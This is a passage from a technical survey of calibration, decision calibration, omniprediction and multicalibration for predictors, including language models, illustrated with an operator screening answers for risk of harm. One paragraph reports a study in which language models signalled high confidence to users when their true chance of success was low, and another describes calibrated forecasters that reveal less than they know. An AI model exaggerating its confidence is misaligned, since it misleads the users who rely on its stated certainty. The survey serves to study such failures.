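The logarithmic factor matters at realistic sample sizes. With a million cases, even the smaller factor for calibrated predictors is about 14, so the bound for soft-binned CDL is no better than the one for binned ECE, ignoring constants. In the experiments, however, soft-binned CDL varied least between samples in most settings, and it still tracked swap regret when the best correction did not preserve order. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) explains that low smooth calibration error also protects users who add noise to the predictions before acting. But Bairaktari and colleagues show that the bound on a user's loss then depends on the square root of the error,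 which is harder to estimate precisely.

### Averages and undeclared losses

All these guarantees concern averages over cases. Zhao and colleagues stress that their guarantee is for the hospital, not for any individual patient. The predictor that assigns a 1% risk of harm to all 100,000 queries is decision calibrated for every loss, even though it misstates the risk for specialist queries.

The guarantees also assume that the user looks only at the prediction and that her losses depend only on her decision and the outcome. A doctor who can see the patient may know a better rule than one based on the prediction alone, and a wrong diagnosis may harm some patients more than others. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining decision calibration with multicalibration to cover such users, but for complex inputs such as medical images this would require assumptions about how the losses depend on the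 input.

Decision calibration also guarantees nothing for losses outside the declared set. If a provider has declared losses with two actions and a new drug gives doctors a third, the guarantee doesn't cover the choice among all three.

### Forecasters with interests of their own

A forecaster who benefits from certain actions can satisfy a calibration requirement and still mislead the user. Suppose a vendor supplies the risk predictions for the 100,000 queries and earns a fee for every answer the operator releases. The operator counts each harm as a loss of 1 and each withheld answer as a loss of 0.008, so she releases an answer when its predicted risk is at most 0.8%. The vendor knows that routine queries have a risk of 0.5% and specialist queries have a risk of 5.5%.

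| Vendor's predictions | ECE | Answers released | Harms | Operator's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true risks | 0 | 90,000 | 450 | 530 |
| 0.8% for all routine and 5,745 specialist queries, 5.5% for the rest | 0 | 95,745 | 766 | 800 |
| 0.8% for every query | 0.002 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the second row the predictions are perfectly calibrated, but the operator would do just as well by withholding every answer, because the vendor has mixed in as many dangerous queries as the threshold allows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) describes more generally how an informed forecaster can stay calibrated, and so be right on average, while revealing less than she knows. An auditor who checks specialist queries separately would catch the vendor.

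In the third row, the vendor is permitted a small error, an ECE of 0.002, and uses it to make the operator lose 200 units more than if the vendor had withheld everything. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) works out how a forecaster should use such an allowance when her payoff depends only on the prediction and the user's response to it. The predictions that maximize her payoff are too high at the top of the range, too low at the bottom and accurate in between. The paper also gives a fast algorithm for finding the best predictor under a given limit on ECE.

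A forecaster can still serve its own interests with decision-calibrated predictions. Tang and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds, among the decision-calibrated predictors in a given class, one that is nearly the best for the forecaster. The amount of data it needs doesn't depend on the number of distinct cases. Users still have low swap regret, so they have no reason to stop following the predictions, but they may learn much less than the forecaster could have told them. Tang and colleagues have benign uses in mind, such as a utility forecasting strain on the grid to encourage people to save energy.

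Language models can also misreport their confidence without being told to. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), researchers told models their true chance of success on each task and let them choose a confidence signal for a user, in 100 different situations. In 75 of these, the models signaled high confidence at least half the time when their true chance was low, and in some cases up to 90% of the time. They almost always signaled high confidence when it was justified. The exaggeration persisted with real tasks and a continuous confidence scale, where it made the signals less calibrated and less informative.

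## Can one predictor serve users whose goals are unknown?

Decision calibration protects only users whose losses the provider has declared, and it compares their decisions only with other rules based on the same predictions. An omnipredictor covers every loss in a large family. For each one, acting on its predictions works nearly as well as the best rule for that loss in a chosen class, though the class may not contain a good rule.

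### The definition

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues introduced the idea in *Omnipredictors* (2021). Their example is predicting whether a person has an infectious disease. The same probability may inform whether she can go for a walk and whether she can work in a nursing home, and mistakes do far more harm in the second case. Future treatments may also have drawbacks and benefits that nobody knew about when the model was trained.

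To define the standard, choose a family of losses and a benchmark class C of rules. A rule c(x) recommends an action directly from the case. A predictor f is an omnipredictor with tolerance ε if, for every loss ℓ in the family and every rule c in C,

E[ℓ(k(f(x)), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(c(x), y)] + ε,

where k(v) is the user's best response to the prediction v. The best rule c may be different for each loss, but f stays the same. The true probability p* is an omnipredictor for every family and every class, because the best response to it is optimal in each case.

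A single rule from the benchmark class usually can't serve every user. Suppose a case has two positive attributes, x₁ and x₂, and the true probability is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). A user who acts when the probability exceeds 50% should act when x₁ is larger than x₂, while a user with a threshold of 75% should act when x₁ is more than three times x₂. These two boundaries have different slopes, but the boundaries of a linear score are all parallel, so it can fit one user but not both. Recalibrating the score doesn't change the slope of its boundaries.

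### Why multicalibration is enough

"Omnipredictors" (2021) proves that multicalibration implies omniprediction for all convex losses that don't change too fast with the action. A loss is convex if averaging two actions never gives a loss greater than the average of their losses. Squared loss and absolute loss are examples. The benchmark rules serve as the auditors, so multicalibration means that among cases with the same prediction, each rule's output c(x) is uncorrelated with the outcome.

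For the proof, take a perfectly multicalibrated predictor, any rule c, and all the cases with some prediction v.

1. Among the cases with outcome 1, replace the actions that c recommends with their average. Do the same among the cases with outcome 0. Because the loss is convex, the average loss can't rise. (Nobody could follow this new rule, since it depends on the outcome, but we need it only for the comparison.)
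2. Since c(x) is uncorrelated with the outcome, the two averages are equal. The new rule therefore takes the same action in every case with prediction v.
3. A fraction v of these cases have outcome 1, so the best single action is the best response to v. A user who acts on the prediction therefore loses no more than c does.

The same argument works for every v. For example, suppose a rule gives different doses to patients who all have a predicted risk of 50%, and the average dose is the same for those who fall ill as for those who don't. The variation in dose is unrelated to who needs it, so a constant dose would do at least as well.

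If the predictor is only approximately multicalibrated, the two averages in step 2 can differ slightly. Let α be the limit on the covariance between c(x) and the outcome, averaged over predictions, and let B be the most that the loss can change per unit of action. The tolerance is 2αB, which is 0.02 when α = 0.01 and B = 1. The guarantee also extends to weighted sums of the benchmark rules, with a tolerance proportional to the total weight.

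### A cheaper route

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, found a more direct argument. As before, let R be the average loss with real outcomes and S the average loss with outcomes simulated from f. In the simulation, f is the true probability, so no rule can beat the best response to it. This gives

R(best response) ≈ S(best response) ≤ S(c) ≈ R(c),

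provided that the two approximate equalities hold. A predictor satisfies loss indistinguishability if switching from simulated to real outcomes barely changes the gap between the two losses, S(c) − S(best response).

Ordinary calibration guarantees the approximate equality on the left. For the one on the right, the difference between R(c) and S(c) is

E[(ℓ(c(x), 1) − ℓ(c(x), 0)) · (y − f(x))].

This is a multiaccuracy condition in which the first factor is the auditor. Calibration over the whole population plus multiaccuracy on these derived auditors is therefore enough, even if the losses aren't convex.

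How hard this is depends on the losses. For squared loss the auditor is 1 − 2c(x), so multiaccuracy for the benchmark rules themselves suffices, as it does for the losses used in logistic regression and similar models. If each rule chooses between only two actions, the auditors are nearly as simple for any loss. For arbitrary losses and rules with many possible actions, the auditor can be any function of c(x), and finding violations may be much harder.

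When the simple auditors suffice, training takes far less computation. Suppose the learner that searches for violations returns rules with a correlation of at least 0.1, and the tolerance is also 0.1. Ignoring constants, the known bounds are then about 100 calls to the learner for calibrated multiaccuracy and a million for multicalibration. Gopalan and colleagues implemented calibrated multiaccuracy in fewer than 100 lines of Python. In preliminary experiments with several common losses, its predictor was always competitive with the best linear predictor trained for the specific loss, and sometimes better.

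The chain of inequalities needs each approximate equality in only one direction, so *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) uses a weaker, one-sided condition.

### Good decisions and honest estimates

Omniprediction guarantees decisions that compete with a benchmark, while decision calibration guarantees that users can estimate their losses correctly. A predictor can satisfy either guarantee without the other. Suppose an operator loses 1 for each harm and 0.02 for each answer she withholds. The benchmark class contains every rule based on whether a query is routine (true risk 0.5%) or specialist (5.5%). The best such rule withholds only the specialist answers, for a total loss of 650, with 450 from harms on routine queries and 200 from withheld answers.

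| Predicted risk, routine / specialist | Answers withheld | Loss the operator expects | Actual loss | Omnipredictor for this loss? | Decision calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 1% | None | 1,000 | 1,000 | No | Yes |
| 1% / 20% | Specialist | 1,100 | 650 | Yes | No |
| 0.5% / 5.5% | Specialist | 650 | 650 | Yes | Yes |

The predictor in the second row leads to the best decisions for any withholding cost between 0.01 and 0.055, even though its predictions are wrong. Outside that range, it can lead to bad decisions. For example, an operator with a withholding cost of 0.1 would lose 1,000 by withholding the specialist answers and prevent only 550 harms.

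If a predictor satisfies both approximate equalities in the chain, users can correctly estimate their own loss and the loss they would have had under a benchmark rule. Gopalan and colleagues show that multicalibration can fail to guarantee the second estimate when the loss is (y − t)⁴, where t is the action. For a benchmark rule with t = c(x), the auditor is 1 − 4t + 6t² − 4t³, and residuals that are uncorrelated with c(x) may still be correlated with its square or cube.

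### Nearly the price of a single loss

Achieving omniprediction through full calibration takes more data than omniprediction itself requires. In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) proved that achieving both calibration and multiaccuracy takes at least about 1/ε^2.5 examples, even with a single auditor. Checking calibration requires many examples for each predicted value, so the predictor should use few values, but multiaccuracy requires enough values to follow how the true probability varies with the auditor.

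*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) replaces calibration with a weaker condition called proper calibration. For every threshold, the total bias of the predictions below it minus the total bias of those above it must be close to zero. This suffices because a user who best-responds to predictions effectively faces a proper loss, and every proper loss is a mixture of simple losses that each have one threshold.

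Requiring a proper calibration error of zero again amounts to requiring full calibration, but small errors raise this measure much less than they raise expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a predictor uses 100 values equally often and alternates, from one value to the next, between being one percentage point too high and one too low. Its ECE is 0.01. But the errors on each side of any threshold nearly cancel, so its proper calibration error is at most about 0.0002.

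The table compares how many examples each method needs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The symbol d measures the richness of the method's class of auditors or benchmark rules, which is not the same in every row.

| Method | Predictor | Examples needed | At ε = 0.01, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopalan and colleagues, 2022 | Deterministic | d/ε⁴ + 1/ε¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Okoroafor and colleagues, unlimited computation | Randomized | d/ε² | 100,000 |
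| Okoroafor and colleagues, with an oracle that finds the best-fitting rule | Randomized | d/ε⁴ | 1 billion |
| Gibbs and Tibshirani, proper losses only | Deterministic | d/ε² | 100,000 |
| Noarov and Roth, 2026 | Deterministic | d/ε² | 100,000 |

Learning to minimize a single loss already takes about d/ε² examples in general, so covering a whole family of losses requires almost no extra data. Okoroafor and colleagues achieve a similar result for cases that arrive one at a time. They asked whether the best rate requires a randomized predictor, and Noarov and Roth showed that it doesn't. It remains open whether a method that relies on the oracle can also work with about d/ε² examples.

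### A world model with many users

Gibbs and Tibshirani have in mind a central provider with many users, such as a weather service, or a language model that reports the chance that its output contains an error. A hospital, an insurer and a regulator could consult the same estimated probability of harm from a world model and apply their own thresholds. They wouldn't have to disclose their costs, and the provider wouldn't have to retrain the model for each new user.

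What these users get depends on the benchmark class. Suppose a machine has three switches, each of which is on half the time, and it fails exactly when an even number of them are on. No switch on its own is related to failure, so a predictor that always gives 50% is multicalibrated for all weighted sums of the switches. It is also an omnipredictor for convex losses compared with those sums, but only because the sums are useless too. A rule that predicts failure when at least two switches are on is right 75% of the time, and a rule that counts the switches is always right. A user who sees only "50%" can't do better than a coin toss. (The predictor can also beat its benchmark. *Omnipredictors* gives a case in which the best weighted sum is wrong a quarter of the time and decisions based on a multicalibrated predictor are almost never wrong.)

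The provider can't solve this by including every possible rule. Gibbs and Tibshirani show that the most any user can then lose is between g²/210 and 2g, where g is the average gap between f(x) and p*(x). To keep that loss small, the provider would therefore have to learn p* itself. If it knows only that p* varies smoothly with ten features, halving the gap can take about 4,000 times as much data.

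As with multicalibration, rare harms require a very small tolerance. At ε = 0.005, even the constant 1% predictor counts as an omnipredictor relative to rules based on query type, for all operators who lose 1 per harm. It would fail at ε = 0.0001, but d/ε² would then be 100 million times d.

The users also have to care about the same outcome. The basic omniprediction guarantee, like decision calibration, doesn't cover losses that vary with the individual case. Dwork and colleagues extend omniprediction to losses that depend on information about the case in their work on pseudorandomness and multi-group fairness.

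### Parties who exchange predictions

Users may also have information that the world model lacks. A doctor notices how a patient reacts to touch, while a model has learned from far more patients. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studies conversations in which a user and a model take turns giving a probability until they nearly agree. Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners who start from the same prior and know each other's current estimates cannot disagree. The new protocol replaces ideal reasoning with a form of calibration. In each round, a party's predictions must be right on average over the days on which it gives a particular number in reply to a particular number from the other party.

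This condition keeps the conversation short. If Bob's replies meet it, the average squared error of Alice's last predictions equals that of Bob's replies plus the average squared difference between the two. Each round in which they differ by more than ε on at least a fraction δ of days therefore lowers the average squared error by at least ε²δ. The error starts at 1 or less, so on all but a fraction δ of days they agree to within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 1,000 rounds. If they exchange only recommended actions to agree on what to do, the bound is 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds. An efficient conversion lets any existing model take part, with its original predictions as its opening statements.

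Agreement makes both parties more accurate, but they may still fail to combine what they know. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one toss of a fair coin, and the outcome is 1 if the tosses differ. Both predict 50% and so agree immediately, although the two tosses together determine the outcome. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that rules out such cases. Whenever a benchmark rule that uses both parties' information beats a constant prediction, some rule that uses only one party's information must also beat that constant prediction, at least slightly. The paper also strengthens the calibration requirement, so that for each pair of successive statements, each party's predictions must be as accurate as the best rule in its own class. The parties can then match the squared error of the best joint rule by sharing only their predictions. This result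 holds for linear rules with bounded weights. The coin example fails the condition because neither toss alone helps predict the outcome.

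## Are large networks trained to low loss already multicalibrated?

Błasiok and colleagues proved that, for most network sizes, a network with nearly the lowest squared loss possible for its size is multicalibrated for every group that a much smaller network can identify. But nobody knows how close ordinary training comes to that lowest loss. Similar arguments for language models help explain why models trained only to predict text often have well-calibrated confidence in their answers, and why further training can make that confidence less well calibrated.

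### The theorem

Minimizing loss doesn't make every kind of model multicalibrated. In logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, even the model with the lowest loss can be miscalibrated overall. If a family of models includes the true probability p*, minimizing loss does produce a multicalibrated model, because p* has the lowest loss and is perfectly multicalibrated. But real families are unlikely to include p*, and the theorem doesn't assume that they do.

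The size of a network is its number of nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. Let OPT(n) be the lowest squared loss that any network with n nodes can achieve on the whole population. Choose an auditor size k and a small number α. Then for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, every network with n nodes and a loss within ε of OPT(n) is multicalibrated with tolerance

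γ = √(α + ε)

for all auditors that a network with k nodes can compute.

The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose an auditor c finds a violation of size β in a network f with n nodes. Patching f with βc, as in the audit-and-patch algorithm, lowers the loss by at least β².
2. The patched predictor is itself a network. It needs n nodes to compute f, k nodes to compute c, and two nodes to cut off results below 0 or above 1. Therefore OPT(n + k + 2) is at most the loss of f minus β².
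3. Suppose that k + 2 extra nodes can lower the best loss by at most α. The loss of f is at most OPT(n) + ε, and OPT(n) is at most OPT(n + k + 2) + α. Hence β² is at most α + ε.
4. The best loss can fall by more than α at only a few sizes. It never rises as networks grow, and it stays between 0 and 1. If we move up through the sizes in steps of k + 2, the falls don't overlap, so at most 1/α of them can exceed α. There are k + 2 possible starting points, which gives at most (k + 2)/α exceptions.

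Nobody has to find an auditor or apply a patch. The proof needs only the fact that the patched network exists.

### Unlucky sizes

For auditors with 1,000 nodes, a tolerance of 0.01 and ε near zero, α is 0.0001, so the theorem excludes up to 1,002/0.0001, or about 10 million, network sizes. Błasiok and colleagues call these sizes unlucky. A developer who picks a size at random between one and a billion nodes has at most about a 1% chance of picking an unlucky one. The theorem guarantees nothing about any particular size below 10 million nodes, since all of those sizes could be unlucky.

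When harm is rare, the tolerance needs to be smaller, because a predictor that always returns 1% would pass at a tolerance of 0.01. Lowering the tolerance to 0.001 raises the number of excluded sizes to about a billion. But rare harm also makes step 4 stronger. If 1% of cases lead to harm, a network that always returns zero has a squared loss of 0.01, so the loss can fall by at most 0.01 in total instead of 1. That reduces the number of excluded sizes by a factor of 100, back to 10 million.

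A developer can avoid unlucky sizes altogether by choosing the size and the weights together, so as to minimize

loss + αn/(k + 2).

Adding k + 2 nodes raises the penalty by α. If a network minimizes this sum to within ε, its loss is at most α + ε above OPT(n + k + 2), and the bound on β² follows as before. In the example with a tolerance of 0.01, each extra node must lower the loss by about one ten-millionth to be worth including. The chosen network never needs more than 10 million nodes, because a larger network's penalty would exceed the loss of a trivial network. Błasiok and colleagues suggest thinking of the penalty as the cost of running each node.

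Błasiok and colleagues studied whether a better proof could exclude fewer sizes for juntas, which are functions that read only some of their inputs but can combine them in any way. If a junta's size is the number of inputs it reads, the same proof shows that loss minimization gives multiaccuracy at all but k/α sizes. This bound is within a factor of about 59 of the best possible, because some problems have at least k/(6π²α) sizes where multiaccuracy fails.

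In the construction, a case consists of 101 fair coin tosses, and the outcome is 1 if most of them are heads. A junta of size 100 or less reads at most 100 tosses, so it ignores at least one. An auditor can assign weight +1 when the ignored toss is heads and −1 when it is tails. This weight is independent of the prediction, but its average product with the outcome is about 0.04. Every junta of size 100 or less therefore fails at a tolerance of 0.03, however well it uses the tosses it reads. Networks may fail at far fewer sizes than juntas do, but proving it would require some property of networks beyond the ability of a larger network to include a correction to a smaller one.

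### From the best network to a trained one

The theorem is about what networks can represent. It doesn't cover gradient descent, the usual training method, which may stop well above the lowest possible loss. For a large network nobody can compute OPT(n), so ε is unknown.

The gap between the network's loss and the best loss for its size would also have to be very small. The constant 1% predictor has a squared loss 0.000225 higher than that of a predictor that separates specialist from routine queries. If we set ε to 0.000225 and ignore α, the guaranteed tolerance is 0.015, which allows a bias of 15 percentage points in a group with a tenth of the cases. To limit that bias to one point, the gap would have to be at most 0.000001.

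The theorem also uses the loss on the whole population, while a developer has only a finite sample. A network can fit its training data closely and still do worse on new cases. Błasiok and colleagues think this gap matters less for models trained on each example only once, as most large language models are, because every example is new when it is used. The usual limits of multicalibration for small or unidentifiable groups still apply, and the theorem does not show how to choose k.

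For these reasons, Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that a network with low loss is automatically fair. Their more modest lesson is that checking for multicalibration doesn't conflict with a team's usual goal of lowering the loss, because a team that finds a group on which its network is miscalibrated has also found a way to lower the loss.

A second model can help with this check by forecasting the first model's losses. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) shows that if these forecasts are more accurate than the losses implied by the first model's own predictions, the first model isn't multicalibrated. For example, a prediction of 1% implies an average squared loss of 0.0099, but the constant predictor's actual average is about 0.054 on specialist queries and about 0.005 on routine ones. A loss forecaster that can tell the two types apart would easily be more accurate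 than the 0.0099 estimate, which would show that the constant predictor isn't multicalibrated.

### Text that bounded tests cannot tell from training text

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers minimize the log loss of these predictions on a large collection of text. The analogue of outcome indistinguishability is that no test in a chosen class can distinguish text the model generates from the training text.

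Low loss and indistinguishability can conflict when the family of models is too simple. *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, 2022) considers models that treat all human ages from 0 to some maximum as equally likely. The model with the lowest log loss must set the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest living person at the time, because a lower maximum would give that person a probability of zero. But a sixth of the people this model generates are 100 or older, so a test can easily tell them from a real population. The conflict disappears if the family is rich enough to include models adjusted using the test. Such a model can lower the probability of ages 100 and over, which improves both the loss and the resemblance to a real population.

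*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) extends this argument to passages of text. In this version of the game, a test receives the beginning of a real document, followed by k tokens from either the same document or the model. The tests are recurrent neural networks with at most ℓ nodes and a limited running time, which read one token at a time and keep a running memory. Cao and Vempala prove that minimizing next-token loss produces a model against which no such test has an advantage greater than ε. The model's size grows in proportion to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴ and doesn't depend on the length of the documents.

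The proof again relies on patches. Suppose a test has advantage a and outputs 1 more often for generated text. The patch multiplies the probability of each passage for which the test outputs 1 by e^(−a), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Overlapping passages can't all be patched at once, so the patch treats the text as a series of separate blocks of k tokens. This lowers the average loss per token by at least a²/(4k). A trivial model has a loss of log V, where V is the number of different tokens, so the best loss can fall by more than ε²/(4k) in no more than 4k · log V/ε² of the steps from one size to the next. With k = 10, ε = 0.1 and 50,000 different tokens, that is about 43,000 steps. If a developer picks a starting size at random from ten times as many sizes and trains models at that size and the next one up, there is a 90% probability that the larger model is barely better,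 in which case the smaller one passes the tests.

These tests don't take the model's probabilities as input, so the guarantee is closer to multiaccuracy than to multicalibration. The theorem applies to any model with the lowest loss for its size and running time, even if that loss is well above the lowest conceivable. If the model's average loss were within 0.002 per token of that minimum, a standard inequality would already limit the advantage of any ten-token test to 0.1, without the theorem.

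The main weakness is running time. To apply a patch, the model has to add up probabilities over all possible passages of k tokens, so the theorem's bound on running time grows exponentially with k. Cao and Vempala argue that this is unavoidable for some texts, such as documents that each give a large number followed by its prime factors. A short program can check the factors by multiplying them and testing whether they are prime, but a model given only the number has to factor it to continue the text, which seems to be intractable for large numbers. The theorem covers recurrent networks but not transformers, the design behind most current language models, and it leaves open how much training text is necessary.

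### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

A model can phrase the same answer as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one token or sentence doesn't show how confident the model is in the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) instead samples many responses, groups those with the same meaning, and defines the model's confidence as the share of responses in the largest group. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where its confidence is 70%, its most common answer is correct 70% of the time.

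Nakkiran and colleagues explain semantic calibration through local loss optimality, a weaker condition than having nearly the lowest loss for a given model size. A model is locally loss-optimal if no patch from a chosen family lowers its loss. Their patches multiply the probability of every response that expresses the model's most common answer by e^t, where t depends only on the model's confidence in that answer, and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. They prove that a model is perfectly semantically calibrated exactly when none of these patches lowers its loss.

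For example, suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions on which its confidence is 70%. Multiplying the probability of those answers by about 0.64 and rescaling brings the confidence down to 60%, which lowers the average log loss on these questions by about 0.023. In general, if confidence and accuracy differ by Δ, the loss can be reduced by at least 2Δ². For a gap of one percentage point, the reduction can be as little as 0.0002 per question, so training must achieve very small reductions in loss to remove the gap.

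A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to apply such a patch across many next-token predictions. Let g be the chance, given the text so far, that the response will end up expressing the most common answer. The patched model multiplies the probability of each possible next token by 1 + (e^t − 1)g, with g calculated as if that token had been added, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is a simple change for a model that can already estimate g. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that ordinary training will produce semantic calibration when the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed, whether or not it can identify the correct one.

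This explanation relies partly on the conjecture that pretraining makes every easily learned improvement, on each type of question as well as on average. Błasiok and colleagues' theorem supports a similar claim about the best network of a given size, but not about trained networks. The formula for g shows that a slightly larger model could represent the patch, but not that training would find it.

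The assumption may also explain why image classifiers are often overconfident. Their developers care mostly about accuracy and often continue training after the loss on new images has begun to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text closely and usually stop before it rises.

### What instruction tuning and reasoning do

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition level), and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They sampled 50 responses to each question. They compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with instruction-tuned versions, which developers train further to follow requests. They asked the models to answer in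 a word or phrase, in a sentence or, for mathematics, after written reasoning (chain of thought).

| Model and style of answer | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, short phrase or sentence | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base, chain of thought | No | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned, short phrase or sentence | No | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
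| Instruction-tuned, chain of thought | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

For base models that answered directly, calibration didn't depend on size or accuracy. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers are scattered, because its confidence is then low and can match its low accuracy. The same models were often calibrated on several datasets at once, which is a limited form of multicalibration with datasets as the groups. The theory predicts this when the model can easily identify which dataset a question comes from.

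The effect of instruction tuning on calibration depends on the type of tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with further next-token training on example conversations, and that second version after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor responses that people or other models preferred. The first two were fairly well calibrated, but the third was much worse. Next-token training uses a proper loss, so exaggerating confidence doesn't reduce a model's expected loss. Preference training rewards good responses but doesn't reward accurate probabilities for them.

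Chain of thought causes a different problem. A model can't predict its final answer to a hard question before working through it, so it can't easily apply the patch that would correct its confidence. On GSM8K, the most common answer from a base model with chain of thought was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the 50 responses gave it. If 60% of responses agree on an answer and such answers are right 98% of the time, the confidence is 38 percentage points too low.

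To test the explanation directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on learned to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. Across the five models and three answer styles, calibration was worse where this distribution was harder to predict. The hard cases were chain of thought at every size and full-sentence answers from the smallest model. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could use it on unsolved questions.

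Evidence on reasoning is mixed. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven datasets, most of them scientific. They found that confidence measured by agreement among ten sampled answers remained well calibrated for instruction-tuned and reasoning models, even when responses ran to thousands of tokens. Some of the disagreement may come from how the two teams measured calibration. Müller and colleagues judged every option in a multiple-choice question separately, while Nakkiran and colleagues scored only the most common answer. Müller and colleagues also summarized their results by the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even when confidence is consistently too low or too high. If confidences of 50%, 60% and 70% go with accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%,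 the correlation is perfect but the model is underconfident by at least 20 points. However, their calibration plots also showed that confidence matched accuracy well, so the conflict isn't fully resolved.

Other measures of confidence did much worse in the same tests. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on a single answer letter, whether or not it was right. When asked to state their confidence, models mostly repeated a few high numbers. Müller and colleagues point out that no later correction can restore information that the scores have lost. Reasoning models differed by developer. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread over several options, while gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one early. Where the scores still carry information, adjusting them can help. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level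 Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) proposes tuning the sampling temperature, which controls how widely a model spreads its probability over tokens, instead of fixing it in advance.

### Next tokens, correct answers and true statements

Calibration means something different for the next token, for the correctness of an answer and for the truth of a statement. Suppose 80% of the texts that discuss a question repeat a popular misconception. A model that gives the misconception a probability of 80% is perfectly calibrated about the next words of those texts. If the model answers such questions in the same way, its most common answer has a confidence of 80% and is always wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect semantic calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because its correct answers differ from what the training text would lead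 a model to predict. Sampling more responses doesn't help, since they share the same error.

Semantic calibration also covers only the most common answer. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in 70% of its responses, Sydney in 25% and Melbourne in 5%, the guarantee applies to the 70%. It doesn't imply that answers with a 25% share are right 25% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues consider calibration of the whole distribution too strong to expect from training, because it involves a family of patches too large to learn.

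An operator who asks a world model whether releasing an answer will lead to harm needs the probability of one particular statement, and that probability is usually small. If there are only two possible answers and "no" is always the more common, calibrated confidence in "no" also gives a calibrated probability of harm. But 50 sampled responses are too few to measure such a small probability. If the model would answer "yes" 1% of the time, all 50 responses will be "no" in about 60% of samples. Low loss on text makes that 1% meaningful only if the training text resembles a record of similar queries and their consequences. If the text mostly contains people's opinions about which queries are dangerous, the model will be calibrated about those opinions.

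## What is found when real predictors are checked group by group?

On tables of personal attributes, ordinary training often leaves little error within groups for post-processing to remove. It leaves more on images, text and language models' answers, though applying the same correction to every case removes much of this error. Most of the broad tests use demographic groups, so they are a poor guide to how predictors perform on the kinds of question a world model has to answer.

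### Nine datasets

Hansen, Devic and colleagues ran the first broad test in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024). They used five tables of data about people, on subjects such as income and credit default, plus two text datasets and two image datasets. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, mostly by attributes such as race, sex and age, and left out any group with less than 0.5% of the cases. They compared plain training with ordinary recalibration, which ignores the groups, and with multicalibration, both applied after training. For multicalibration they tried the audit-and-patch algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and a newer one based on repeated games. On the tables alone, they ran these algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 trained models.

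The main measure was worst-group error, the largest smoothed calibration error in any group. On four of the five tables, multicalibration lowered this error by about 0.01 at most for simple neural networks, which was not statistically significant. On the fifth, a set of mortgage applications, the error fell by 0.03 to 0.07 for several kinds of model. But the lowest error there required holding back 40% of the training data for post-processing, which made accuracy about 2% lower than its highest level, reached with only 10% held back.

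Holding data back is necessary because a network fits its training data so closely that it leaves the algorithm almost no bias there to correct. When Hansen and colleagues reused the training data on the credit-default table, worst-group error rose by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models.

On images and text, multicalibration helped in five of six cases. The largest gain was for a vision transformer on Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node tissue images, where worst-group error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 with almost no loss of accuracy. But isotonic regression, which finds the best order-preserving correction, also lowered the error in four of the six cases. The table gives some of the worst-group errors.

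| Model and data | Plain training | Better multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| DistilBERT, online comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

Isotonic regression doesn't use group membership. It can still help the worst-calibrated group if the model is overconfident in much the same way across groups, because one correction then suits them all, but it can't help when groups need opposite corrections. It would not change the predictor that assigns a 1% risk of harm to all 100,000 queries.

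The naive Bayes row needs a caveat, because on the medical survey the audit-and-patch algorithm reached the same error and the same 83.5% accuracy whichever of six models it started from. This is probably because its best settings used all the data for patching and left none to train the starting model. About 17% of people in the survey have the outcome, so always predicting "no" would be about 83% accurate. The plainly trained network reached 86.4%.

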